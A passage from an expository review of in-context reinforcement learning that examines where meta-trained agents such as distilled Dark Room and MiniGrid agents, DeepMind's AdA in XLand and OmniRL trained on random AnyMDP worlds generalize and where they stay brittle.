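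In the bandit test, the agent coped with a deliberate change in the task distribution, but a simple rule could have done so too. Suppose an agent stays with an arm until a pull gives no reward, then picks another at random. If ten arms give rewards with probabilities of 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 10/11, this rule averages about 0.69 rewards per pull in the long run, compared with 0.5 for random choice and 0.91 for the best arm. The rule works equally well whether the good arms are odd or even. The test therefore shows that the distilled agent had no strong preference for odd arms, but not how sophisticated its rule was.

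Tests that change something other than the reward's position are more informative. Sinii and colleagues ran such tests in a version of Dark Room where each action is a sequence of three moves, using 50 of the 125 possible sequences in training. A distilled agent kept its performance when they moved the goal to new positions, but its success rate fell when they shuffled which network output triggered which sequence, or replaced the 50 sequences with new ones. These changes would not affect an ordinary algorithm that learns from scratch, because it starts with no information about what each action does. They affected the distilled agent because its weights encoded what each action did in training.

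In this case the brittleness had moved from the location of the goal to the meaning of the actions. Adding shuffled actions to the training data did not remove it, but Sinii and colleagues' redesigned network, which gives each action a random code, handled all the new action sets.

### Goals near the edge

New goal positions can also be an easier test than they seem. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual Dark Room test to training on the black squares of a chessboard and testing on the white ones. Training goals surround every new goal, so an agent may be able to reach it by blending routes it learned in training.

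They therefore placed goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edge in the test. The agent could not see either, and it incurred a cost for each obstacle it hit. In the grid world, the distilled agent, which had copied a version of PPO designed for safety, improved over successive trials. But an agent trained directly on reward and cost improved faster and performed better in the end. In versions with simulated robots, the distilled agent found the goal more often as it gained experience but did not learn to hit fewer obstacles.

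This is the reverse of the bandit result, possibly because the source algorithms differ. UCB tries all ten arms in every bandit, whichever ones are good. An algorithm that trains on central goals finds its reward near the centre and gains little by continuing to explore the edge, so its histories contain few thorough searches there.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this explanation. Kwon and colleagues replaced the source algorithm with a purpose-built teacher that first searches for the hidden goal and then exploits what it has found. The teacher searches more widely when it has more of its cost budget left. They recorded one set of histories with every budget at the maximum and another with varied budgets, then trained the same kind of network on each. In the two robot navigation environments,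 success on edge goals was nearly twice as high with varied budgets, although the training layouts were still centred. With varied budgets, the simulated car reached the goal in about 49% of its final trials, whereas the earlier distilled agent had rarely reached it.

Changing the histories changed which tasks the agent could handle, as one would expect if the brittleness lay in the histories. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a 2026 survey, likewise calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable in distillation. However, Kwon and colleagues had to design a separate search method for each type of environment, so part of the generality came from the designers. For the other simulated robot, success stayed below 35% with every method.

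### New types of task

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to the test that the Alignment Forum post asked for. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with walls, lava, keys and doors, in which all tasks share one observation format. They trained agents on six task types together. Four involved crossing a room with walls or lava to reach a goal square, one involved unlocking a door with a key, and one involved moving a ball that blocks a locked door and fetching an object from behind it. They then froze the weights and tested the agents on four other task types that never appeared in training.

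Zhang and colleagues' own agent is a modified form of distillation. They label each step in the training data with the average score of the source agent that took it, which they call the context value. The network learns to predict the context value as well as the next action. At test time it adds the predicted value to its memory at every step, so later actions can depend on it.

They compared this agent with plain distillation and with a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action instead of the source agent's next one. The table gives the success rate on each new type, followed by the average score per trial, which can be at most 1:

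| New task type | Plain distillation | With context value | Decision-Pretrained Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger lava room | 100%, 0.64 | 100%, 0.81 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Key, door and goal, 6×6 | 90%, 0.45 | 100%, 0.76 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Key, door and goal, 8×8 | 100%, 0.44 | 100%, 0.63 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Four connected rooms | 75%, 0.11 | 65%, 0.19 | 25%, 0.23 |

A rule that only returns the agent to the site of an earlier reward would not get it through a locked door, so these agents had learned more than the post describes. But they scored higher on new tasks that were more like the training tasks. The larger lava room is a harder version of a training type. The key-and-door tasks combine two familiar parts, unlocking a door and walking to a goal square. The four-room maze, in which both the agent and the goal start in random rooms, is the least like the training tasks, and all three agents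 did badly there. Plain distillation solved 75% of these mazes but scored only 0.11 on average, so most of its trials must have failed or taken very long.

On new layouts of the six training types, agents with the context value scored between 0.90 and 0.97. The lower scores on new types suggest that a gap remains, though part of it may be because the new types are harder. The evidence also falls short of what the post's author wanted, because keys and doors were part of the training. It shows that distilled agents can recombine familiar elements but does not show whether they can learn unfamiliar ones.

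The Decision-Pretrained Transformer's zeros may be specific to this setting. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a network of this kind on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control and driving, and tested it on 46 others. They report that distillation on a similarly broad set of tasks had generalized poorly to unseen ones. On unseen robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, their agent improved on the distilled agent's scaled score by 63%. But both agents began that comparison with expert demonstrations of the new task in memory, so it measures how well they follow examples rather than how well they learn by trial and error.

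### After a poor trial

Zhang and colleagues also found a weakness that appears without any change to the environment. In Dark Room, a distilled agent that was doing well occasionally had a poor trial by chance, and its performance then often recovered only slowly over the following trials.

They suggest that the agent adjusts its behaviour according to the total reward of a few trials, so one unlucky trial can mislead it. They present this as an interpretation, not a proven account of what the network computes. The training method suggests a second explanation, which the Alignment Forum post also raises. In the learning histories, poor trials come mostly from unskilled source agents early in their training. A network with a poor trial in its memory may therefore predict the actions of an unskilled agent, and those actions produce more poor trials.

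The context value made such drops less frequent in five of the six training types. In the key-and-door type, for example, the share of trials that scored at least 5% below the previous one fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. In one lava type, it rose from 3.7% to 5.2%. The MiniGrid agent stores the highest value it has predicted so far, so a poor trial cannot lower the number in its memory. This may explain part of the benefit.

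Two further tests fit the second explanation and show how much the improved agent depends on what its memory contains. The agent normally scored 0.94 on one of the wall-crossing types, but its score fell to 0.09 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the stored value with zero, which in training had marked the actions of very weak source agents. Training with a memory of 200 steps instead of 400 reduced the score on the same type to 0.04, even though the test used only new layouts of a familiar task.

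## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent in XLand

In the grid worlds used to test algorithm distillation, a new task often differed from the old ones only in where the goal was. DeepMind used the RL² recipe to train a much larger agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), in a 3D world where the rules also change from task to task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) reports that AdA works out new tasks about as fast as people do, which is strong evidence that in-context adaptation can remove brittleness. The team also wrote tasks by hand to find where the agent fails.

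### A failure in Alchemy

Two years earlier, DeepMind researchers had tried a similar approach on a smaller scale, and it barely worked. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built a game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. A hidden "chemistry", one of 167,424 possible, determines what each potion does to each stone, and it changes after ten trials. Some regularities hold in every chemistry. For example, potions come in pairs with opposite effects, so a player who has seen what the red potion does also knows what the green one does.

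Because the researchers had designed the whole task distribution, they could program an ideal player that tracks which chemistries are still possible. It scored 284.4 points over ten trials. A simple rule that applies random potions to a random stone until the stone reaches its top value scored 145.7. The better of the two trained agents, which used a transformer for memory, scored 156.2.

This agent's moves revealed the chemistry, but it did not use this information. The ideal player needed fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first, while the agent used just as many. When Wang and colleagues removed the 3D graphics and supplied the chemistry as an extra input, the agent scored close to the ideal, so it could plan with the chemistry but had not learned to infer it. In the version without graphics, training the network to predict extra facts, such as how many potions of each colour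 were present, also raised its score close to the ideal, with no extra information at test time. The network could therefore carry out the right procedure, but it had not learned this from reward alone. The test chemistries came from the same generator as the training ones, so unfamiliar tasks did not cause the failure.

### Worlds with hidden rules

Alchemy inspired the main feature of XLand 2.0, the environment in which AdA trained. Each task combines a world (a terrain with objects in it) and a game (a goal and a set of rules). Some tasks also have a second player. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera. It receives a coded description of the goal, such as holding a black cube, and earns reward while the goal is met. A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds.

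The rules, called production rules, make objects appear and disappear. For example, when a yellow sphere comes within a metre of a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A game can hide some or all of its rules, so the player has to experiment.

A program generates each task by picking a goal at random and building a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to get the objects in the goal. It then adds up to ten distracting objects, along with dead-end rules that can use up something the player needs. Finally, it hides a random part of the rules.

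The generator can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks, and the team drew a pool of 25 billion from it for training. All of them draw on the same small set of four shapes, three colours and four relations (touching, being near, holding and seeing), and rules can also negate the relations. AdA's task prior therefore covers almost any combination of rules, but it is narrow in other respects. The agent always has the same body and controls and meets the same kinds of object, and most tasks require it to pick things up.

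Three parts of the training method mattered most:

- **Memory.** AdA uses a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores internal activations from earlier steps. Its memory reaches back about 1,800 steps, or six trials of the longest kind. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in XLand, but most of the difference disappeared when the team let it look up its own stored activations.
- **Curriculum.** Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy to learn from. The team kept an archive of tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own reward were most inaccurate in the last trial, and trained it on those. As AdA improved, the tasks in the archive became more complex.
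- **A teacher.** For the first 4 billion of its 100 billion training steps, AdA also learned to match the choices of a smaller agent that had already trained in XLand. This is ordinary distillation, which copies a finished agent rather than a learning history. In a separate comparison without a teacher, a large network did worse than a small one. With a teacher, the large network was clearly better.

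Training took about five weeks on 64 Google TPU chips, including a week to train the teacher, and AdA was still improving at the end.

### Improvement on held-out tasks

The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, giving it between 1 and 13 trials on each. To put the results on a common scale, the team also fine-tuned a copy of AdA, training its weights further on the test tasks. Each score is AdA's last-trial reward divided by the fine-tuned copy's best last-trial reward, so the difference between the score and 1 is an estimate of the residual gap.

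AdA's scores rose with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came between one trial and two, but AdA kept improving after that. With a single trial, it still scored as well as an agent trained only on single trials. A second version of AdA, trained partly on cooperative tasks for two players, improved on almost 90% of its test tasks.

In one hand-written task, "Wrong pair disappears", the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the objects needed to make it. With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes destroyed the objects it needed. With more trials, it collected the right objects more directly, and after eight its reward was close to that of the fine-tuned copy.

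An agent with memory can seem to adapt when it is only keeping track of time. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) raises this possibility for agents in XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source set of grid worlds that Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) modelled on XLand. AdA receives a clock and a count of the trials remaining. But in the last trial, these inputs are the same whether it is the agent's first trial or its thirteenth, so they cannot explain why AdA's last-trial score rises with the number of trials.

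The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. The team excluded every game in the training pool and used new terrain, so AdA could not have memorized the solutions. Still, the test tasks were well inside the support of the training distribution, and none changed the controls, the physics or the look of the objects. A small change such as a new hidden rule could ruin the score of an agent trained on a single XLand task. AdA can often find such a rule within a few trials, and to that extent adaptation has removed the brittleness.

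The comparison with people used 30 hand-written single-player tasks. These "probe tasks" cover situations that people find easy to understand but the generator might rarely produce. In "Don't peek", for example, the player earns reward from the start, but looking at an object destroys it, so the best strategy is to stare at the sky.

One hundred people took part after practising on 23 other tasks. Each person attempted a given probe task with only one trial count, from one to eight, which gave about 19 results for each combination of task and trial count. AdA's median score rose with the number of trials at least as steeply as the human median.

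The human players and AdA did not play under equal conditions. People saw a sharper picture and could read the goal and any visible rules for as long as they liked before each trial, but they also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA had trained for the equivalent of more than a century of play, so the result shows that it adapts as fast as a person at test time but doesn't show that it needs as little experience overall.

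### Moving objects without lifting them

Some of the probe tasks defeated AdA. The clearest case is "Spacer tool", which people solved and AdA did not. In several of the probe tasks, including this one, the usual way of moving an object destroys it. The table compares "Spacer tool" with two others:

| Probe task | What destroys the objects | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Push, don't lift | Lifting them | Push them with the body |
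| Spacer tool | Lifting or touching them | Push them together with another object |
| Transform to transport | Lifting or touching them | Turn one into something safe to carry, move it, then turn it back |

The Adaptive Agents Team says that situations like "Spacer tool" are extremely rare in XLand. "Push, don't lift" is also unusual, because the vast majority of XLand tasks require lifting, but the player can still use its own body. Comparing the two could show what AdA lacks. An agent that solved "Push, don't lift" but failed "Spacer tool" would have trouble with tools in particular, while an agent that failed both might be able to move objects only by lifting them. The team gives "Spacer tool" as its example of a task that only people solved, but does not compare the two tasks.

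"Spacer tool" seems to be out-of-distribution because it is rare rather than because it lies outside the support of the training distribution, since XLand's rules can express it. A task that rare adds almost nothing to the average reward that training maximizes.

The curriculum may make the problem worse. If AdA never earns a reward on some task and has learned to expect none, its predictions are accurate, so the task will not enter the archive of tasks with large prediction errors. The team also tested a simpler filter, which rejects any task on which AdA scores about the same as an agent that does nothing. With either method, AdA would get little practice at a skill it lacks completely, even when the generator produced a task that required it. The team did not test this explanation.

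"Transform to transport" shows that a task can also be difficult when its actions are common but the plan is unusual. Triggering rules and carrying objects are both routine in XLand, but here the player turns an object it needs into something else and later changes it back. Most of the generator's chains lead towards the objects in the goal, so AdA would have had little reason to learn to transform those objects into something else first.

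AdA solved a version of "Small workstation" that people could not. The player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off the edge. People probably failed because this demands very precise control.

### Demonstrations as a test of the prior

An agent that still fails after many trials may never have seen the evidence it needed, or may have seen it and been unable to use it. A demonstration helps distinguish these explanations. In the first trial, an expert controlled AdA's body while AdA received the usual observations in its memory. AdA then played the remaining trials itself. It had never trained with such demonstrations.

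A fine-tuned copy of AdA served as the expert for all 30 probe tasks. AdA's median score was higher with a demonstration than without one at every number of trials, but it stayed below the expert's score. Demonstrations worked well for short routes and for solutions with up to two rules. When a solution needed three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to experimenting. Demonstrations did not help with long routes either, probably because the full demonstration did not fit in AdA's memory.

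Two of the probe tasks reveal a bias that AdA picked up in training. Both take place in the same world, with a yellow cube on the right and a black cube on the left. The player sees its target from the starting point, then loses sight of it and has to choose a path. When AdA had only a few trials, it scored lower if the target was the yellow cube. Without help, it tended to go to the black one. It may have preferred black cubes or the left-hand side, but colour and side always change together in these tasks, so the results don't show which. Repeating the test with the colours swapped would settle the question.

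After one demonstration by a person or by the fine-tuned copy, AdA went to the yellow cube in its second trial. Its prior was wrong but correctable, like the Beta(50, 5) prior that delayed the bandit agent's switch to the better arm. The demonstration gave AdA, in one trial, the evidence it would otherwise have had to find itself.

The team also gave AdA demonstrations by human experts on six of the tasks. AdA came close to the best possible score on the yellow-cube task and on a short climb to a hidden pyramid. It still failed "Spacer tool", "Transform to transport" and a long search for a cube. None of the demonstrations gave AdA an ability it had not already shown. The team concludes that the tasks AdA failed may be too far from the training distribution.

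Poor exploration is unlikely to explain the whole failure on "Spacer tool", because AdA had a successful solution in its memory and still could not reproduce it. It may never have learned the movements involved, such as steering one object by pushing it with another, and having someone else's solution in memory does not supply that kind of skill.

The fine-tuned copy also failed "Spacer tool" and "Transform to transport", even though the team had trained its weights on the probe tasks. The failures are therefore not due to the limits of in-context learning alone. But this does not prove that the network cannot solve these tasks. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning works only if the agent sometimes earns a reward, and the copy may never have reached the goal by chance. Training it to imitate the human demonstrations would have been a better test.

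This failure also shows a weakness in the residual-gap test as the team could apply it. If the fine-tuned copy fails a task too, there is no gap between it and AdA, which could be mistaken for a sign that the brittleness is gone. AdA's shortfall is visible here only because people solved the task.

### The number of trials in training

AdA trained on adaptation periods of one to six trials. At test time it kept improving up to about 13 trials, roughly twice the longest period it had trained on, and then stopped improving.

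The team then trained agents on up to 24 trials and extended their memory from 1,800 steps to 7,200. A small recurrent network first summarized the recent history, and the memory then stored only every fourth step, so the extension needed no additional computation. Together, these changes let the agent keep improving for more than 30 minutes.

Training the agent on a longer series of trials improved its later scores even with the original memory, but a longer memory alone did not, because the agent had never learned to use it. Duan and colleagues' maze agent had likewise stopped improving after the number of trials it trained on. In XLand, the brittleness depended mainly on the length of the series the agent had practised on. Designers can remove this limit if they know in advance how many trials the agent will need.

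AdA also does not plan its exploration around the number of trials. Although it is told how many remain, its score in the first trial was almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. An agent that explored more when it had more trials might score lower at first and higher later. The team suggests that giving up early reward may not help in XLand. It also notes that training may have discouraged AdA from doing so, because AdA learned from the reward in every trial and valued later rewards slightly less. If the second explanation is right, AdA could do badly on tasks where the agent has to give up reward to get useful information, such as the oracle bandit.

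### What a wider task distribution bought

To measure the effect of task breadth, the team trained networks of the same size on two pools of tasks. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on the test tasks. The difference was greatest at the 20th percentile of task scores, so the added breadth helped most on the tasks where agents were weakest. The larger pool also helped a larger network more than a smaller one, which suggests that large networks are more prone to overfitting a limited pool.

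Repeated exposure to the same worlds and games may explain how an agent could overfit 200 million tasks. These agents trained for 25 billion steps, and each task accepted for training was used for 30 adaptation periods. At typical trial lengths, that is enough for roughly 1.25 million tasks, a small fraction of either pool. Over that many tasks, a typical world would come up about 300 times in the smaller pool and about 25 times in the larger. A typical game would come up about 25 times in the smaller pool and only two or three times in the larger. This rough calculation suggests that AdA gained from more varied worlds and games, not from the larger number of combinations itself.

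In another experiment that supports this, the team replaced all the terrains with a single empty room but kept the same goals, rules and objects. To keep the number of tasks similar, it used 5,000 different starting arrangements of the objects. In the empty room, scores fell once the transformer had more than 42 million weights, while with varied terrain they kept rising up to at least 75 million. Each agent was tested on tasks from its own training distribution, so even on familiar kinds of tasks, going beyond 42 million weights helped only when the training terrain was varied.

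The two groups also had different teachers. The teacher for the empty-room group came from a line of more than six generations of agents that began in the original XLand, and the team says it cannot separate the effect of the teacher from that of the terrain. A cleaner way to study the number and variety of tasks is to generate whole worlds at random, as the OmniRL project does.

These experiments show that breadth improves scores on tasks from the training generator, but not whether a larger pool helps with "Spacer tool". Drawing 125 times as many tasks from the same generator leaves a rare kind of task just as rare. To make it common, a designer would have to think of the missing situation and then change the generator.

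### Later agents

There seems to be no independent replication of AdA in XLand 2.0. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, still treat AdA as the end point of their history of the field. They also warn that researchers test agents on different benchmarks and with different performance measures, which makes it hard to tell how much newer methods improve on older ones.

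*METTA* (2026) tests a memory-based agent on families of Meta-World robot-arm tasks that were absent from training, and reports success rates up to about 40 percentage points above those of competing methods. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the idea of training over several trials to language models. It trains them on games such as Minesweeper and tests them on others such as Mastermind.

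DeepMind researchers have also returned to Alchemy with language models that had no special training for it. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) turned the game into text and tested four models, the newest from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat the random rule, which agents trained on Alchemy had barely beaten. But no model improved significantly from the first trial to the later ones, in Gemini's case apparently because it had already learned enough to do well in the first trial.

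When the researchers prompted the four models to summarize their observations after each trial, all but o4-mini improved. The models already had the information in memory, as the original Alchemy agent had, and writing it down helped them use it.

Sawyer and colleagues also changed the chemistry without warning after ten trials. With summaries and some hints about the rules, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered fully. GPT-4o had learned the first chemistry well but did no better than the random rule after the change. Without summaries and hints, Gemini and Claude did not recover either. With only ten runs per condition, small differences between models mean little, but a model that had learned one set of rules could not always replace it with another.

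Unlike AdA, DeepMind's later agent for 3D worlds, SIMA 2, started from a Gemini model (SIMA Team, 2025). The team trained it on recordings of people playing video games, and then with reinforcement learning. Its prior therefore includes what Gemini learned from text and images, as well as what it learned from the games. The team tested it on games that were absent from this training, including Minecraft and ASKA, and reports that its skills carried over to new environments. SIMA 2 can also learn skills that its original training left out, by practising in a new world on tasks that Gemini sets and scores and then training on the results. This changes its weights, so it is not in-context adaptation.

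## OmniRL: training on randomly generated worlds

AdA could rely on having the same body, controls and kinds of object in every XLand task. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such regularities. They argue that a network uses the knowledge of its tasks stored in its weights whenever that is enough, and develops a general way of learning only when the training tasks have little in common. They therefore trained a network called OmniRL entirely on small worlds with randomly generated rules, then tested it on standard problems it had never encountered.

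Training on randomly generated worlds directly targets the task prior, because an agent with few expectations about its task has few that can be wrong. But a generator of random worlds is still a task distribution, and when the researchers trained an agent on worlds from a different generator, it failed completely on one of the tests.

### How AnyMDP builds a world

The generator, AnyMDP, produces Markov decision processes, which are bandits when they have only one state. The agent always observes its exact state as a number, without images or coordinates. Domain randomization only varies the settings of one base task, whereas AnyMDP randomizes where each action leads, what reward follows, where trials begin and which states end them.

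Worlds generated purely by chance are poor training environments. If any action can lead to any state with similar probability, an agent that moves at random soon visits every state, including the best one, and planning adds little. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that the most obvious way of sampling worlds produced simplistic patterns. They wanted the best states to be reachable, but hard to reach by luck.

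AnyMDP therefore ranks the states from worst to best and limits movement along the ranking. An agent acting at random can climb at most a quarter of the ranking in one step, or 16 ranks in a world of 64 states, and from the higher ranks it is more likely to move down than up. Each state must also be reachable from the ones below it.

The banded transition matrix is a table of transition probabilities with the ranked states along both sides. The entries for larger upward jumps are zero, and the rest form a band around the diagonal. Wang, Shao and colleagues proved that if the limits are strict enough, the share of time a random agent spends in a state shrinks exponentially as the rank rises, but never reaches zero. The generator also shuffles the state numbers, so a state's rank can't be read from its number.

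The average reward for moving from state s to state s′ with action a is

μ(s, a, s′) = r(s′) + c(s, a) + v(s) − v(s′)

Here r depends on the new state and rises with its rank, c is a random penalty or bonus for the action, and v is a random number attached to each state. Along a path, the v terms of neighbouring steps cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. The v terms make individual rewards misleading but have little effect on which route is best. The generator then adds noise to the rewards, calculates the best policy, and discards worlds that are too easy.

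### A teacher that does not act

In algorithm distillation, the network imitates the same learner that produced its training records. OmniRL uses one policy to produce the records and another as the target for imitation. The behaviour policy acts in the world and fills the history, while the reference policy only labels each step with the action it would have taken.

The behaviour policy changes from trial to trial. It may be a random agent, an expert, a short-sighted planner or an ordinary learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. The reference policy is always an oracle, which has access to the world's true rules and calculates the best action from them. Training minimizes

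L(θ) = − Σ_t w_t log P_θ( a*_t | h_{t−1}, s_t )

At step *t*, a* is the oracle's action, s is the current state, and w is the step's weight. The history h contains the behaviour policy's actions, so most of the actions in the network's memory differ from the ones it learns to output.

Training is arranged this way because at test time the network's memory fills with its own actions, including its mistakes. Varied behaviour in training makes such histories more familiar, while the labels still give the best action. A tag beside each past action marks the kind of policy that chose it. About 15% of the tags are hidden during training, and at test time the agent's own actions are tagged "unknown". With the same data and amount of training, this method clearly outperformed algorithm distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on new AnyMDP worlds. Removing the tags reduced its lead.

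The network explores even though the oracle, which already has the answer, never does. With an empty history, the network cannot predict which action the oracle would choose, so it spreads its probability over all of them. Its choices narrow as experience accumulates.

Exploration of this kind can miss actions that are useful only for the information they reveal. In the eleven-armed "oracle bandit", for example, a teacher that already knows the best arm would never pull the arm that reveals it, so a network that imitates the teacher gets no examples of pulling it. Zighem and Vie (2026), who trained a similar agent in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, acknowledge this problem. They write that imitating the best policy is the right target for learning from fixed records, but that the best way to explore may be very different.

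### From recognizing worlds to learning them

The central experiment varied how many worlds a network trained on. Four networks each received 128,000 sequences of 8,000 steps, all from worlds with 16 states and five actions. The sequences came from 100 worlds for the first network, 1,000 for the second, 10,000 for the third and 128,000 for the fourth. The first network had 1,280 sequences from each world, and the fourth had one.

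Wang, Shao and colleagues measured how much experience improved each network's predictions of the oracle's action. If L₀ is the loss with an empty memory and L_t is the loss after *t* steps, the normalized gain is

d_t = 1 − L_t / L₀

A gain of 0 means that experience did not help, and a gain of 100% means that the network predicts the oracle perfectly.

| Worlds in training | Best gain, familiar worlds | Steps to 80% gain, familiar worlds | Best gain, new worlds | Steps to 80% gain, new worlds |
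|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 880 | 17.9% | not reached |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | not reached | 38.0% | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 2,400 | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | 5,200 | at least 84.8% | 5,100 |

The network trained on 100 worlds gained a lot from experience in those worlds and very little in new ones, which is characteristic of task recognition. Identifying one of 100 known worlds takes about as much information as seven yes-or-no answers. Learning a new world requires finding out where each of 80 combinations of state and action leads and what reward it gives. Recognition is much faster when it works, but it doesn't help in a world outside the training set.

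Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that as the number of worlds grows, storing each one in the weights becomes harder, and a procedure that works in any world becomes the better way to reduce the loss. The speeds in the table support this explanation. The network trained on 10,000 worlds needed 2,400 steps in familiar worlds and 3,900 in new ones, so it was probably still recognizing some of the familiar ones. The network trained on 128,000 worlds took about equally long in both, so having trained on a world no longer gave it a visible advantage there.

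Broader training slowed adaptation. In familiar worlds, the network with the broadest training needed about six times as many steps as the one with the narrowest, so the most brittle network would rank first in a short test on familiar worlds. Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge such agents by their performance at the end of a long adaptation period. That is reasonable for measuring generality, but a designer whose agent gets only 1,000 steps in each world may prefer the narrowly trained network, provided the worlds are familiar.

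Increasing the number of training worlds from 10,000 to 128,000 hardly changed the best gain on new worlds and made adaptation to them slower. The larger set mainly protected the network against overtraining. With 10,000 worlds or fewer, performance in new worlds peaked and then declined, even while performance in familiar worlds kept improving. The peak came after 2,000 training updates with 100 worlds, 14,000 with 1,000 and 72,000 with 10,000. With 128,000 worlds, performance in new worlds did not decline within the experiment's 80,000 updates. Training for longer on a fixed set of tasks can thus make an agent more brittle without this showing in its scores on those tasks.

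The evidence has two weaknesses. The network trained on 1,000 worlds never reached an 80% gain even in familiar worlds before its training stopped, so the evidence that adaptation time rises comes from the other three networks. Also, the gain measures how well a network predicts on recorded histories, not the reward it earns by acting, though for the full-sized OmniRL, losses on recorded histories closely followed results in live play.

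### Tests outside the generator

The full OmniRL model trained on 512,000 sequences of 12,000 steps each, generated in worlds with 16 to 128 states. Its test problems came mostly from Gymnasium, a standard collection of reinforcement-learning environments. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a grid without stepping off a cliff. In FrozenLake, it crosses ice with holes in it, and in the slippery version two moves out of three go sideways. In Pendulum, it has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there.

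The specialist used to measure the residual gap is PPO, trained from scratch on each problem with settings tuned to that problem. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches the best policy. The table gives the best score within 10,000 trials and the number of trials needed to reach it. The last column shows results for the same network trained on worlds from Garnet, an older generator.

| Problem | OmniRL | PPO | OmniRL trained on Garnet |
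|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 100%, 65 trials | 95.9%, 2,700 trials | 63% |
| FrozenLake, not slippery | 99.8%, 35 trials | 96.8%, 2,100 trials | 75.1% |
| FrozenLake, slippery | 79.5%, 245 trials | 95.6%, 4,700 trials | 31.3% |
| Pendulum, gravity 1 | 90.5%, 40 trials | 99.3%, 990 trials | 0% |
| Pendulum, gravity 9.8 | 73.4%, 165 trials | 98.3%, 930 trials | 0% |

On CliffWalking and ordinary FrozenLake, OmniRL closed the gap without updating its weights and in a small fraction of the trials PPO used, even though its training contained no grids, cliffs or ice. On slippery FrozenLake, a 16-point gap remained.

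In Pendulum, OmniRL fell from 9 points behind PPO to 25 points behind when gravity was raised from 1 to Earth's 9.8, while PPO's score barely moved. At Earth's gravity the motor is too weak to lift the pole directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. This requires a longer plan and more precise timing, which may explain OmniRL's drop.

The comparison with Garnet is the most useful part of the table for locating the brittleness. Garnet's worlds are also random, but each action leads to a few states picked from anywhere in the world, so the states don't form a sequence that the agent must work through. The Garnet-trained network scored 99.0% on Garnet worlds of 16 states, but only 47.8% on AnyMDP worlds of that size and nothing on Pendulum. The AnyMDP-trained network scored 95.3% on AnyMDP worlds and 85.9% on Garnet worlds. Training on a different task distribution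 changed which tasks the agent failed, which suggests that the brittleness comes from the task prior.

AnyMDP's band is thus an assumption about tasks, and it fits these tests well. Wang, Shao and colleagues sorted the states of Gymnasium problems by how often a random agent visits them. They found the same banded pattern, and the rarely visited states tended to be the valuable ones. People apparently design problems in which good outcomes take effort, so an agent trained on AnyMDP starts with a suitable prior for such problems.

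OmniRL also did worse on five-armed bandits, a very easy kind of problem, scoring 82.5% compared with 91.3% on AnyMDP worlds with 64 states. Q-learning with an exploration bonus scored 92.1% on the same bandits. A bandit has one state and the training worlds had at least 16, so bandits were outside the training distribution even though they were simpler than anything in it.

### What the designers still had to supply

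OmniRL can handle problems with at most 128 states and five actions. Pendulum's angle and speed vary continuously, so the researchers divided them into 60 classes by hand. When a problem had fewer than five actions, they assigned the unused outputs to valid actions.

Wang, Shao and colleagues also rescaled or rewrote the rewards. In CliffWalking, for instance, the agent received 1 for the goal, −1 for the cliff and −0.03 for any other step. They found that proper reward shaping was important for OmniRL to work. This is relocated brittleness, because someone has to understand a new problem well enough to translate it into the format and range of rewards that the network can use.

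Sequence length was less of a constraint. The network was first trained on sequences of 12,000 steps, but its loss on longer histories began to rise only beyond about 80,000 steps. The researchers then trained it further on sequences of 512,000 steps. AdA stopped improving at roughly twice its training length.

*ICR-RL* (2025), which presents a rival method, criticizes OmniRL for being restricted to discrete environments and for depending on massive training on reinforcement-learning records. Its own agent reuses a general-purpose prediction model that was never trained on such records. This avoids the need to generate worlds, but the model still has a prior from its own training data.

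Zighem and Vie see the choice of training worlds as the main problem. They say that no work on in-context reinforcement learning treats the design of the prior as a primary goal. That seems unfair to AnyMDP, but their experiment supports the broader point. They trained a small network on synthetic worlds with two to a few dozen states. In most of these worlds, actions lead to nearby states in a hidden layout such as a chain or a grid. The network receives a summary table instead of the full history. For each action in each state, the table records how often the agent has tried it, the average reward and where it led. The table does not grow with experience, so old evidence never drops out of memory.

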